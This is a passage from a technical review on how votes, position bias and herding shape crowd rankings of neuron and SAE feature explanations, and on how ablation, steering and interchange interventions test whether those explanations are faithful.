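Some people may copy more strongly than this, by always choosing whichever explanation is ahead. A wrong lead can then last forever. If r is the probability that an independent voter chooses the better explanation, and a proportion c of voters follow the leader, then while the worse explanation leads, the better one gets votes only from independent voters, at a rate of (1 − c) × r. It can't catch up if that rate is below one half, which happens when

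c > 1 − 1/(2r)

Close contests are the easiest to distort, because followers need to make up only a sixth of the voters if r is 0.6, but three eighths if r is 0.8. Hisakado and Mori (2011) found in *Digital herders and phase transition in a voting model* that this kind of lock-in requires followers to see at least the last three votes. Followers who see only one or two do no worse than independent voters.

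From their own laboratory experiments, Hisakado and Mori estimated that people who herd fall between the two types. The probability that such a person chooses an option is

½ × [1 + tanh(3.8 × (the option's current share − ½))]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. If 60% of earlier voters chose an option, a herder chooses it about 68% of the time, and if 75% did, about 87% of the time. With r = 0.6, solving their equations for herders of this kind shows that a wrong lead could last only if they made up about 70% of all voters. Whether early errors persist thus depends heavily on how strongly people copy.

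### Evidence that crowds correct themselves

Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, argues that people usually don't copy each other enough for a wrong lead to last. A lead lasts only if later voters choose the leading option at least as often as earlier ones did. If 90% of people have chosen the worse option and 77% of the next group choose it, the group after that sees a smaller majority and is less likely to follow it.

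Those two percentages come from an experiment by Goeree and colleagues (2007), one of several that van de Rijt reanalysed. Participants had to guess which of two urns a coloured ball came from. Each saw one ball in private, as well as everybody's earlier guesses. When about 90% of the earlier guesses were wrong, 77% of participants also guessed wrong, and when about 64% were wrong, 57% did. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants heard a group of actors give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. Only 37% repeated it even when the actors were unanimous, and 9% did when one person gave the right answer.

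Salganik and Watts (2008) tested false popularity on Music Lab. Once some downloads had accumulated in two of its worlds, they reversed the ranking, so that the most popular song appeared last with the least popular song's download count. In 20 of the 24 pairs of songs that swapped places, this gave the worse song a false lead. People then downloaded the worse songs more often than their quality warranted, but the better song gained ground in all 20 pairs. The experiment ended before the recovery was complete. Among the second half of participants to arrive after the swap, the original favourite led the original last-placed song by 99 downloads to 58 in one world and by 75 to 74 in the other.

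Van de Rijt also reanalyzed the first Music Lab experiments, comparing each world's ranking with the ranking by people who saw no counts. The rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. When songs appeared in random order, it averaged 0.63 for the first half of the downloads and 0.78 for the second half. Random samples of people who saw no counts reached 0.79 in the second half, so influence had almost stopped distorting the order. When the site sorted songs by popularity, the average rose only from 0.57 to 0.66, compared with 0.75 for the samples without counts, and in one of the eight worlds it fell. Van de Rijt regards correction as nearly complete in both experiments, but a gap of 0.09 remained when songs were sorted by popularity.

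In an experiment, van de Rijt asked online workers seven questions with two options each, such as which of two pieces of music they preferred. Among those who answered alone, between 31% and 41% chose the less popular option. Another group saw false counts that gave this option about 93% of the votes. The first hundred people in that group chose it about half the time, but later participants chose it less often, and the false lead eventually disappeared in all seven questions.

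A third group saw an option only if one of two randomly selected earlier participants had chosen it. If both had chosen the same option, the program automatically recorded it as the new participant's vote. In this group, the worse option kept its lead in two of the seven questions. A website that displays only the top-voted explanation creates a similar situation, since few people will vote for an explanation they never see.

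### Places on the page

Sorting by votes turns a small lead into a better position, which can attract votes even from people who ignore the count. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman, 2019) studied this on Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow. Until August 2009, the network put the older of two tied answers first, and after that it ordered them randomly. The older answer was up to 30% more likely to win a vote when it was always first than when the order was random. With about 15 answers on the page, its chance was about 45% when it was always first and 35% when the order was random. Since a random order puts it below its rival half the time, its chance in the lower place must have been about 25%.

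The researchers also had online workers choose the best answers to real questions from a site for people learning English. 228 of the workers saw made-up scores, with the answers sorted by score. When there were eight answers, 68% of choices went to the top four, compared with the 50% expected if position had no effect. Once the researchers allowed for position, the size of the score made no significant difference. They note that the design couldn't fully separate the effects of score and position, because a higher score always meant a higher place.

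With two answers, position made almost as much difference in the experiment, where scores were random, as it did on Stack Exchange, where real votes decide the order. With eight answers, the top one did better on Stack Exchange than in the experiment, perhaps because it often deserved to be first.

Length matters too. *The Myopia of Crowds* (Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues, 2016) analysed 23 million votes in 250 Stack Exchange communities. Of the dozen or so properties of an answer it examined, votes were most closely associated with the answer's place on the page and its share of all the words in the competing answers. Both associations were stronger when there were more answers. The absolute number of words had a slightly negative association, so voters may have noticed answers that took up more of the screen without preferring long answers as such. In a list of feature explanations that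 are mostly three or four words long, a ten-word one would stand out in the same way.

People were also more likely to vote for an answer after the asker had accepted it than before, although acceptance didn't change the text. A high automatic score shown beside a feature explanation could attract votes in a similar way. The study is observational, and the paper acknowledges that it can't completely separate these habits from the quality of the answers, so long answers that rise to the top may sometimes be the best ones.

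### Herding and plausibility

Herding gives more weight to the first few votes, and so to whatever luck or taste produced them. It doesn't in itself favour plausible explanations over faithful ones. The false votes on the news site helped comments chosen at random, and the copying model gives two equal explanations the same chance.

This is clearer in the earlier version of the selection model, where voters give plausibility three times the weight of faithfulness and also have private preferences. In the most extreme herding, everyone copies the first voter, so that voter's choice wins.

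| How the crowd chooses from ten explanations | Winner's plausibility | Winner's faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Many people vote independently | 1.46 | 0.49 |
| Everyone copies the first voter | 1.06 | 0.35 |

Herding makes the winning explanation about 27% less faithful and about 27% less plausible, because other voters' private preferences no longer cancel out the first voter's. The three-to-one preference for plausibility already existed before anyone saw a vote count.

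Herding can occasionally help. A crowd that copies its first voter is right as often as one person. If each voter is right more than half the time, an independent majority would do better. But if misleading examples cut each voter's chance of being right to 40%, the copying crowd is right 40% of the time, compared with about 25% for a majority of eleven independent voters. The copying crowd does better only because its vote reflects one person's reading of the misleading examples instead of eleven people's.

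Self-correction has the opposite limitation, because it brings a ranking back to what people would have chosen alone, whether or not that is accurate. In the urn experiment each participant saw a different ball, so the group had more evidence than any member, but Neuronpedia's players all saw the same top examples. If those examples show only the towns near Berlin and not the letter c, and the full explanation takes an early lead by accident, self-correction will return the crowd to the incomplete one.

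Herding could favour one type of explanation if early voters differ from later ones. Voters who copy specialists would benefit from some of what the specialists learned by testing an explanation, but they would gain nothing useful by copying people who vote for their own or their friends' explanations. The order of submission also matters. On Neuronpedia a machine-written explanation was often there first and could collect votes before anyone had written a better one. Players complained that these explanations were too vague, so their early start could have worked against accuracy.

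A ranking also needs many votes to recover from a bad start. In van de Rijt's experiment, the worse option began about 100 votes ahead. If 40% of later voters choose it, every hundred votes reduce the lead by only 20, so it takes about 500 votes to disappear. Smaller leads disappear sooner, but copying makes them more common. When independent voters are right 60% of the time, the chance that the first three votes all go to the worse explanation is 0.4³, or about 6%. If half of the voters after the first copy, it rises to

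0.4 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 20%

because each later voter then has a 70% chance of repeating the mistake. Undoing such a start takes 18 votes in total if nobody copies and 117 if half do. With only about 500 votes cast by the time the full version of Neuronpedia's game opened, very few neurons could have had even 18.

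## Causal tests of feature explanations

A crowd that corrects its early mistakes still needs a way to check whether its favourite explanation is true. The texts that activate a feature are poor evidence of how it affects the model's output, so researchers test this effect with interventions, which change the feature's value while the model runs. They have run such tests on explanations from different methods and on explanations with high automatic scores, but not on explanations ranked by votes. The results therefore show how often reasonable-looking explanations are wrong, but not whether voters would have chosen them.

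### Removing, raising and swapping a feature

The simplest intervention is *ablation*, which means setting a feature to zero. Researchers run the model on a text up to the SAE's layer, convert the model's vector into feature values, set one value to zero, rebuild the vector, and run the rest of the model. They then compare its predictions with those it makes when the feature keeps its value. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example from Google's Gemma 2 9B. After the words "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating one feature raised the probability to 0.403, so the feature had been making "Turkish" less likely.

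The comparison has to allow for the SAE's own errors. An SAE never rebuilds the vector perfectly, so substituting a rebuilt vector can change the output even if every feature keeps its value, as *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, get round this by using a rebuilt vector in both runs:

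effect of ablation = output(rebuilt vector without the feature) − output(rebuilt vector)

Steering raises the feature instead. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, use the rule

new value = old value + s × a_max

where a_max is the highest activation of any feature at that point and s sets the strength. They steered Gemma 2 with a feature that promotes the word "hair", starting from "She saw". With weak steering the model wrote about a woman in black clothes, as it might have done anyway. With the right strength it wrote about "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess", and with too much it just repeated "hair". A correct explanation can therefore fail a steering test if the researchers choose the wrong strength.

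An *interchange intervention* replaces a feature's value on one text with its value on another. Suppose the explanation of a neuron is "years". Researchers first run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation. They then run it on "The year after 2023 is", which it normally completes with 2024, but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one and change nothing else. If the model now outputs 2001, the neuron was carrying the year. If it still outputs 2024, or an unrelated word, the explanation has failed on this task.

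*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a long treatment of deep learning theory, treats ablation as evidence that a feature is necessary for some behaviour and steering as evidence that it is sufficient. A feature can be sufficient without being necessary. If two features both promote war as a topic, the model may still write about war when one of them is ablated, because the other remains, although raising either one would make it write about war. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features behind a chatbot's personas, used steering because ablation often missed features that mattered.

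### An audit of GPT-4's best explanations

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues applied both interchange interventions and a test of activations to GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL. Bills and colleagues had published these explanations for about 300,000 neurons, but only about 1,700 had a simulation score of at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues drew 300 at random from that group, so they tested only explanations with scores in the top 0.6%.

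To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each explanation and write a sentence around each one. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each word fitted the explanation. They checked the results by hand and removed faulty or ambiguous sentences. Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50. In other words, about a third of the texts that should have activated a neuron did not, and half of the texts that did activate it fell outside its explanation. A combined measure,

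F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

averaged 0.56. When the researchers paired explanations with random neurons it was zero, so the explanations did contain real information.

The correlation between F1 and the simulation score was −0.1 across 300 explanations, all with simulation scores between 0.8 and 1. The score therefore could not identify the best of many explanations that all looked good, and voters often face the same kind of choice. The result doesn't show whether an explanation with a score of 0.9 is better than one with 0.3.

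The recall test was strict because it counted any activation above zero, while GPT-4 had written its explanations from the strongest examples. A voter could correctly decide that an explanation fitted all of those examples and endorse it, even though it missed half of the texts on which the neuron was active.

Some of the errors would have been hard to spot on a page of examples. One neuron, explained as "days of the week", was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on", and the days it missed did not follow "on". An accurate explanation would have to mention the preposition and the websites, making it longer and odder than "days of the week".

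Another neuron's explanation was "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". The researchers wrote pairs of sentences that differed mainly in one adjective, such as a pandemic having a "negligible" or a "drastic" impact on the economy. The neuron was about equally active on large and small changes. The researchers also inspected 100 explanations with recall errors by hand and found that at least six had missed the opposites of the words they named. Most of the missed texts, however, were unrelated to the explanation and formed a separate theme, as one would expect of a polysemantic neuron.

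GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons are often unclear. More than 30% contain the phrase "related to". Another explanation is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", and a reader can't tell whether it covers question marks. Two people could vote for that explanation while expecting the neuron to behave differently.

For the interventions, Huang and colleagues chose six common concepts, including numbers, verbs, locations and time expressions, which together covered about 80,000 explanations. They gave the model two tasks for each concept, using only inputs it already completed correctly. One task was to name a country's capital, and another was to name the day after a given day. Because they doubted that one neuron alone could change an answer, they swapped the values of many neurons at once, using 256 pairs of prompts for each task. They then counted how often the model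 gave the other prompt's answer.

The researchers chose which neurons to edit in three ways. The first was by explanation, taking the neurons whose explanations matched the concept and had the highest scores. The second was at random. The third was by activity, taking the neurons that were most active on the relevant words in the test prompts and least active on the other words. On most tasks, choosing by explanation worked about as well as choosing at random. The exception was numbers, where choosing by explanation worked better than choosing at random but still far worse than choosing by activity.

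A single neuron may be too small a unit for this kind of test. Huang and colleagues found no task on which swapping one neuron changed the model's answer as expected. Swapping every neuron in a layer, or in several consecutive layers, did change the answers. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activity best matched the concept accounted for 80% of the effect, but that 20% is still hundreds of neurons. A neuron could respond to years exactly as its explanation predicts and contribute too little to change an answer. The failed test would then be no reason to reject the explanation of what activates the neuron.

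That excuse is weaker for the comparison between groups, because the groups of neurons chosen by activity were the same size and had much larger effects. But choosing by activity had the advantage of using the words in the test prompts, whereas GPT-4 wrote its explanations from ordinary text without knowing the tasks.

### Explaining what goes in and what comes out

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether explanations based on activating texts also describe a feature's effect. In their output test, a language model matches the explanation to one of three sets of steered text. Each set has 12 texts of up to 25 tokens, made from three neutral openings at four settings, two that raise the feature and two that push it the other way. The same increase can barely change the text for one feature and ruin it for another, so the researchers set the strength by how far it shifted the model's predictions.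 When they doubled the shift, a feature for buying things produced strings of the word "purchase". *SAEExplainer* still used the same kind of test in 2026.

The researchers compared three kinds of evidence from which GPT-4o mini could write an explanation:

- *MaxAct* uses activating texts, as Neuronpedia's standard explanations do.
- *VocabProj* multiplies the feature's vector by the matrix that the model uses to score possible next tokens. GPT-4o mini then sees the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest.
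- *TokenChange* raises the feature while the model reads 32 random passages, and lists the tokens whose scores change most.

They also combined these, either by giving GPT-4o mini all the evidence at once or by joining the three finished explanations. The table gives the percentage of explanations that passed each test for two sets of SAE features, with margins of error of two to three points.

| Explanation | Llama 3.1 8B, input test | Llama 3.1 8B, output test | GPT-2 small, input test | GPT-2 small, output test |
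|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | 56.4 | 49.6 | 44.4 | 44.1 |
| VocabProj | 20.2 | 48.2 | 23.7 | 42.8 |
| TokenChange | 25.4 | 53.1 | 25.4 | 43.4 |
| All evidence given at once | 62.7 | 51.6 | 60.4 | 47.2 |
| Three explanations joined | 39.1 | 55.5 | 42.4 | 46.9 |

Guessing would give 33.3% on the output test. If the language model either recognises the right set or guesses, the share it recognises is

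(score − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3)

which is about 24% for MaxAct explanations of the Llama features and 16% for those of the GPT-2 features. For another group of GPT-2 features, taken from a different part of each layer, MaxAct scored 34.0%, which is no better than guessing. The input test has no such floor. An explanation fails it if none of the test sentences activates the feature, so pass rates can fall close to zero.

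MaxAct explanations described inputs much better than explanations from the other two single methods. In this table, the other two did not describe outputs clearly better than MaxAct, but they did for one large group of Gemma 2 features, where VocabProj scored 56.5% on the output test and MaxAct scored 49.2%. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that the output test is noisy. A low score can also mean that the feature has little visible effect, or an effect that is hard to put into words.

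Combining the evidence helped with both tests. For the Gemma features, the combinations scored 6% to 10% higher than the best single method. Giving GPT-4o mini all the evidence at once generally worked best for inputs, while joining the finished explanations worked best for outputs. But for the Llama features, the joined explanations did much worse on inputs than MaxAct alone, perhaps because part of each one describes the output, which led another language model to write test sentences that didn't activate the feature.

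One further method resembles ranking explanations by vote, except that an automated score picks the winner. Transluce, an AI research organisation, had produced several explanations of each neuron in a version of Llama 3.1 8B from its activating texts, and kept the one with the best simulation score. This raised the pass rate on the input test from 85.6% to 89.8%, the highest of any method for those neurons. On the output test, the selected explanations still did worse than VocabProj and TokenChange. Using evidence about inputs to choose among explanations thus produced better descriptions of inputs, but didn't make up for the missing evidence about outputs. People voting on explanations with only activating texts to go on would probably face the same limit.

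The text that activates a feature often differs from the output the feature promotes. The researchers compared MaxAct and VocabProj explanations that had passed both tests for 100 Gemma features. The explanations were similar in 41% of cases. In 23% they described different aspects that made sense together, in another 23% the VocabProj explanation was more general, and in 13% the researchers saw no clear connection. For one feature, MaxAct produced "References to political events and milestones", while VocabProj produced a description of days, weeks and weekends. A voter who saw only texts about politics would think the VocabProj description was a mistake.

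Neuronpedia's data lists some features as "dead" because no text in the collection activated them, so voters have no activating texts to look at. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote new inputs for such features, based on the tokens each one promotes. These inputs activated 62% of the dead features in one part of the model and 9% in another.

### People judging a feature's effects

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also asked six graduate students to score explanations of 100 Gemma features on how well they described what activated the feature and, separately, its effect on the model's writing. The students scored MaxAct explanations higher than VocabProj ones on activation and lower on effect. They gave explanations based on all the evidence the highest scores on both. So when people had evidence about both a feature's activation and its effect, their preferences broadly agreed with the automatic tests.

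This is encouraging for voting, but the comparison is between methods, not rival explanations of one feature. Six graduate students scoring explanations for a study may also be more careful than visitors to a website.

VocabProj's lead on outputs was smaller than the researchers had expected from the automatic test. They suggest that people find a feature's effect hard to judge because they have to notice slight changes across many pieces of text. In a separate exercise, three graduate students took the three-way output test, and the language model did better than they did. The full test for one feature is far more work than voting in the Neuronpedia game, since it involves 36 short texts (up to 900 tokens in total), many of them slightly garbled by the steering.

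The researchers add that MaxAct may have had an unfair advantage on inputs, because the students compared its explanations with the same texts GPT-4o mini had used to write them. Machine-written explanations had the same advantage in the early Neuronpedia game.

Showing voters some steered text would probably help them judge explanations of a feature's effects, but less than showing activating texts helps them judge explanations of its inputs. Voters who found the steered text confusing might choose whichever explanation sounded best. A site could make the task easier by asking people only which of three texts fits the explanation, much as Oikarinen and colleagues asked workers only what was in a picture. Even then, the students' results suggest that a language model might choose more accurately.

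### Clear activating texts with weak or varied effects

Guo and colleagues use an example to explain why knowing exactly when a feature is active may not reveal what it does. Suppose two quantities inside a model always have the same value on ordinary text, and the output depends only on the second. The first quantity then predicts the output perfectly, but if a researcher raises it by 1 and leaves the second alone, the output doesn't change. Researchers can't discover this by observing the model on ordinary text, because the two quantities always change together.

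Their Turkish example shows the same thing in a real model. A statistical method selected 39 features whose activity was related to the model's answers about countries' languages. Ablating the top-ranked feature hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403. The researchers picked this example afterwards as an illustration, but they also tested the point across four models. Predictions based on how a feature's activity varied with the answer got the direction of an ablation's effect right in only 17% to 35% of cases, compared with 91% to 97% for predictions based on gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny internal changes.

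A prediction of no effect counted as wrong, and many of the features were inactive at the one position in the text that the prediction used, so the low figure doesn't mean that activity usually points the wrong way. The study didn't involve written explanations, but a voter who looks at activating texts and infers what the feature makes the model write makes the same kind of inference.

Arad and colleagues found that features with a clear relation to the input seldom have a clear effect on the output. They gave each feature an input score, the share of its most strongly activating tokens that were among the 20 tokens it should promote according to its vector. They also gave it an output score, which measured how much more likely raising the feature made those 20 tokens. In samples of 100 features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models, features in the first half of the layers tended to have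 high input scores and output scores near zero, while the pattern was reversed in the last third.

One early feature activated on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82. Under strong steering, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". The "hair" feature, from a late layer, had a high output score and an input score of zero, so a voter reading the tokens that activated it most would not have found "hair" among them. The texts that activate a feature with a low input score may still share a pattern, but it differs from the words the feature promotes. If these results hold for other models, votes based on activating texts should be a better guide to the role of early features than of late ones.

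The difference matters when choosing features for steering. When Arad and colleagues discarded features with low output scores, steered texts contained about twice as many of the intended words. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can do SAE research, several agents found features that separated two kinds of text almost perfectly, but very few of those features steered the model reliably.

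Some features may not promote any particular set of words. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, looked for features whose ten most promoted tokens were similar in spelling and meaning and stood out from the rest. About a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models qualified. That share depends on cut-offs the researchers chose, but ablation supported the distinction. In at least 88% of pairs, removing a qualifying feature changed the score of its leading token more than removing a comparable non-qualifying feature did.

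Liu and Deng also identified features that affect attention, the process that determines which earlier words a model draws on. Ablating these features changed attention far more than ablating comparable ones. The explanation "legal documents" might correctly describe the texts that activate such a feature but miss its effect, which could be to make the model attend to a particular kind of earlier word. A voter could not learn this from the activating texts or a list of promoted tokens.

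A feature's effect can also change from one text to the next. Hoang and colleagues ablated the same features in many contexts and checked whether the model's predictions shifted in a consistent direction. They selected 239 features that were active during tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt or following a made-up rule. Only three of these had a consistent effect. The researchers also used three kinds of SAE to test features involved in recalling which country a city is in. Effects were consistent for 5 of 7,715 features in the first kind, 14 of 1,167 in the second and 6 of 1,750 in the third, though between 14% and 36% of these factual features had effects that varied in only a few ways. The study covered one layer of one small model, and many features gave no clear result either way.

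Features can be important even when their effects are inconsistent. When Hoang and colleagues removed nine features together on one of the tasks, the model's accuracy fell from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other features that were similarly active left it at 93.6% on average. A feature that helps the model copy has to promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. "Copies a word from earlier in the text" could therefore be a correct explanation of a feature with inconsistent effects, but it would probably fail a steering test that began with "I think", because there would be nothing to copy.

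## Whether interventions are a sound standard of faithfulness

Causal tests can reject a correct explanation, or support a wrong one by luck or through a side effect of editing the model. An intervention's result should therefore take priority over a popular explanation only if the intervention tests what the explanation claims and the result comes from the feature rather than from how researchers altered the model.

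### Measures that rank explanations in opposite orders

Accepted measures of faithfulness can disagree about which of two explanations is better. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this with a model that gives its prediction a score of 20 on the basis of four inputs. Removing one input at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Each explanation assigns the four inputs a number for their importance, and three measures judge it:

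- *Infidelity* is the average squared difference between the importance numbers and the actual drops.
- *Sufficiency* is how far the score falls when the model sees only the two inputs that the explanation ranks highest.
- *Comprehensiveness* is how far the score falls when the model sees everything except those two.

| Importance of the four inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
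|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does better on one measure. The first perfectly predicts how much the score drops when any single input is removed, but its two top-ranked inputs on their own give a score of only 1.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that accuracy can only be judged against a definite claim, and that these explanations leave the claim open, so two of the measures need not be faulty. Picking out two inputs could mean that the prediction depends on them, or that they are enough to support it. Which of these it means has to depend on how the explanation is used.

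The main example is the notice that an American lender must send when it refuses credit. Suppose a short credit history and heavy borrowing together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method that divides the joint effect equally gives the first two factors 2 each, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the omitted factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed ones. The notice is therefore a poor guide for an applicant checking for errors, even though the method divides responsibility sensibly.

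The proof doesn't apply to feature explanations. It concerns explanations of single predictions, which researchers test by changing the input to a fixed model, and its framework excludes tests that intervene on the model. The point about claims still applies, because the explanation "war" could mean that a feature is active on texts about war or that it makes the model write about war. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' input and output tests measure different things, so when they favour different explanations, that is no reason to distrust either test.

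Tests of the same claim should agree, but tests of features agree only moderately. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) compared several measures of how clear the pattern is in the texts that activate a feature. Across 56 features, the correlations between pairs of measures ranged from 0.46 to 0.74. The paper compared different features, and rival explanations of a single feature may be harder to tell apart.

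### Pushing the model outside its normal range

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that common interventions often cause internal activity unlike any the model produces by itself. This can be harmless if later layers ignore the difference. But it can also activate pathways that the model never uses on ordinary text, and the output may still match the researchers' prediction.

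Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built such routes deliberately. They added hidden pathways to four language models that none of the test prompts activated. They could then switch the pathways off to see which interventions depended on them. In one task, the model reads "The king from Paris said that" and continues with "he" or "she". They used a standard method that searches for the direction in the model's activity that best switches the answer. With three of the four kinds of pathway, 81% to 100% of the method's successes came mainly through the planted route. Someone who saw only the changed pronouns would have attributed the change to the model's own mechanism.

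Two common measures of how unusual the edited activity was didn't expose the problem on this task, and they placed the false successes closer to normal activity than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen's own check worked better. It forces each later neuron back into the range it has on ordinary prompts with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. But the check was unreliable for the fourth kind of pathway, in which every neuron stays within its usual range and only the combination is abnormal.

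Experiments with planted pathways don't measure how often natural pathways produce false successes. In the unmodified models, the check flagged at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions. It flagged about 30% of successes in one model on a grammar task, but only when the researchers excluded the directions most likely to carry the real signal from the search. The 0.8% figure is good evidence that obvious false successes are rare, but almost no evidence that subtle ones are, because the check caught at most 2.6% of the subtle ones Liu and Chen planted.

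Researchers can reduce the risk with SAE features by steering at strengths the feature reaches on ordinary text. Guo and colleagues used gradients to predict the effects of steering. When they steered by about a feature's highest observed activation, the predictions nearly always had the right direction. At five times that strength, most observed effects differed from the predicted effect by more than half the predicted size. A feature's behaviour at strengths it never reaches is therefore poor evidence of what it normally does.

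A label can fit a feature's effects at one steering strength and not at another. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a Gemma 2 feature whose activating texts suggested it represented an AI's disclaimers about itself. Without steering, 97.2% of the model's answers to introspective questions contained a disclaimer. Moderate negative steering reduced that share to 61.1% and raised the share of answers written as "we" from 5.6% to 100%, while the text remained fluent.

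A similar feature in Qwen3 1.7B gave a less clear result. Amplifying it replaced many disclaimers with musings on contemplation, but 84 of the 96 answers were heavily repetitive, and the usual detector of broken text flagged none of them. For another Qwen feature, an apparent change of meaning was mostly word loops and nonsense. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 Qwen features and found no other clean switch, partly because the text had usually broken down by the time its style changed. They recommend steering at several strengths and checking text quality at each.

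### Random directions and matched effects

A large enough push in any direction will change what a model writes, so researchers compare a feature's effect with that of random directions of the same size. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) did this for directions built by contrasting examples of opposite behaviours. Steering moved the model towards the intended behaviour by 0.124 on the study's scale, compared with 0.001 for random directions of the same size. The effect also stayed near zero when the researchers scaled random directions to disrupt unrelated prompts as much as the real ones did.

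A single random direction is a weak control. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), steering in a random direction shifted the measured outcome by 6.6 percentage points, and by 7.8 points at double the strength, though steering in the intended directions had much larger effects. *Many Are My Names* tried 50 random directions in each of three layers. Between 15% and 31% of them had a consistent effect on the model's writing, compared with 74% to 79% of the real features. Someone who found a pattern in text steered with one feature would need to know how easily people find patterns in text steered in random directions.

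Steering every feature at the same strength isn't a fair comparison either. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) found that features need different amounts of steering to produce the same effect. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore matched effects instead of strengths, but this may take some features far beyond their normal range. The two controls would then conflict, so the most informative result would include both the effect at ordinary strength and the strength at which an effect first appears.

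### Error from the SAE

The error in an SAE's reconstruction can be mistaken for a feature's effect. Suppose the model's score for the next word "Turkish" is 10. It falls to 8 when researchers replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, and to 7 when they also ablate a feature. Comparing 10 with 7 would attribute a three-point drop to the feature, although two of those points come from the SAE's error.

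Hoang and colleagues avoided this by comparing two reconstructions, which here gives the correct figure of one point. But both runs take place in a model that the SAE has already disturbed, and the feature might have a different effect in the original. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* gives an edit that leaves the error where it was:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

where h is the model's original vector, z holds the feature values, z′ is the same list with one value changed, and D converts feature values back into the model's space. If nothing in z changes, h′ equals h and the output stays the same. Guo and colleagues used edits of this kind. Of all the objections to interventions this is the easiest to answer, although the formula doesn't guarantee that the edited vector is one the model could produce by itself.

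### Effects that depend on the prompt

A steering result can reflect the format of the test. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge whether behaviour was taboo, normal or expected by choosing A, B or C. They built steering directions to favour one judgement over another, then reassigned the letters without changing the directions. With the original letters, steering raised the intended answer's score relative to its rival by 4.63. Under one new assignment, steering still raised the old letter's score relative to its rival by 3.00 but lowered the intended judgement's relative score by 0.33, which shows that the directions had promoted the letter more than the judgement.

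On another set of moral judgements, the effect followed the answer's meaning more than its letter, so the fault doesn't always occur. A label for an SAE feature, such as "socially expected behaviour", could pass an output test in the same misleading way, although Gao and colleagues didn't test SAE features. Changing the answer format and adding open-ended prompts would expose the problem.

Rejecting every explanation whose feature has varied effects would be equally wrong. A fair test of a copying feature would supply words to copy and check whether the model copies them. In other cases the variation does reveal a fault in the label. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a feature labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" that was active mainly after phrases such as "cup of" or "drank". Another feature with a coffee label was active on coffee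 in almost any context. The labels did not mention this difference, which a test on varied sentences would reveal without any intervention.

### True labels for features with little effect

In *SAEScientist-Bench*, AI agents searched for a feature that represented Portuguese. Three agents found one, and steering with it made the model answer unrelated requests in fluent Portuguese. Four other agents submitted features that were also active on Portuguese, but steering with them had no such effect on any of six prompts. "Portuguese text" may still correctly describe the inputs of all these features, because the failed steering test refutes only the claim that a feature makes the model write Portuguese.

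Ablation results can be harder to interpret. Ablating a feature may have no effect because the model doesn't use it, or because the feature was already inactive. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a small artificial model whose concepts were known in advance. Some SAE features pointed in almost exactly the right direction for a concept but were never active when it was present. Ablating them did nothing, since their value was already zero, yet steering with them could still produce the concept. The model had stored two concepts as opposite ends of one direction, and the SAE feature was active for only one end. Bal therefore reports how often each feature was active along with its ablation result. A small check on GPT-2 found one such case among seven matched features, too few to estimate how common such cases are.

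Testing features one at a time can also miss a contribution that several of them share. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that suppressing any one of three Qwen features at a moderate strength left recipes and repair instructions intact. Suppressing all three together sometimes left sentences with meaningless codes where the content should be. This happened in 7 of 72 outputs, compared with none of 360 when they suppressed other sets of three features.

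### Matching the test to the claim

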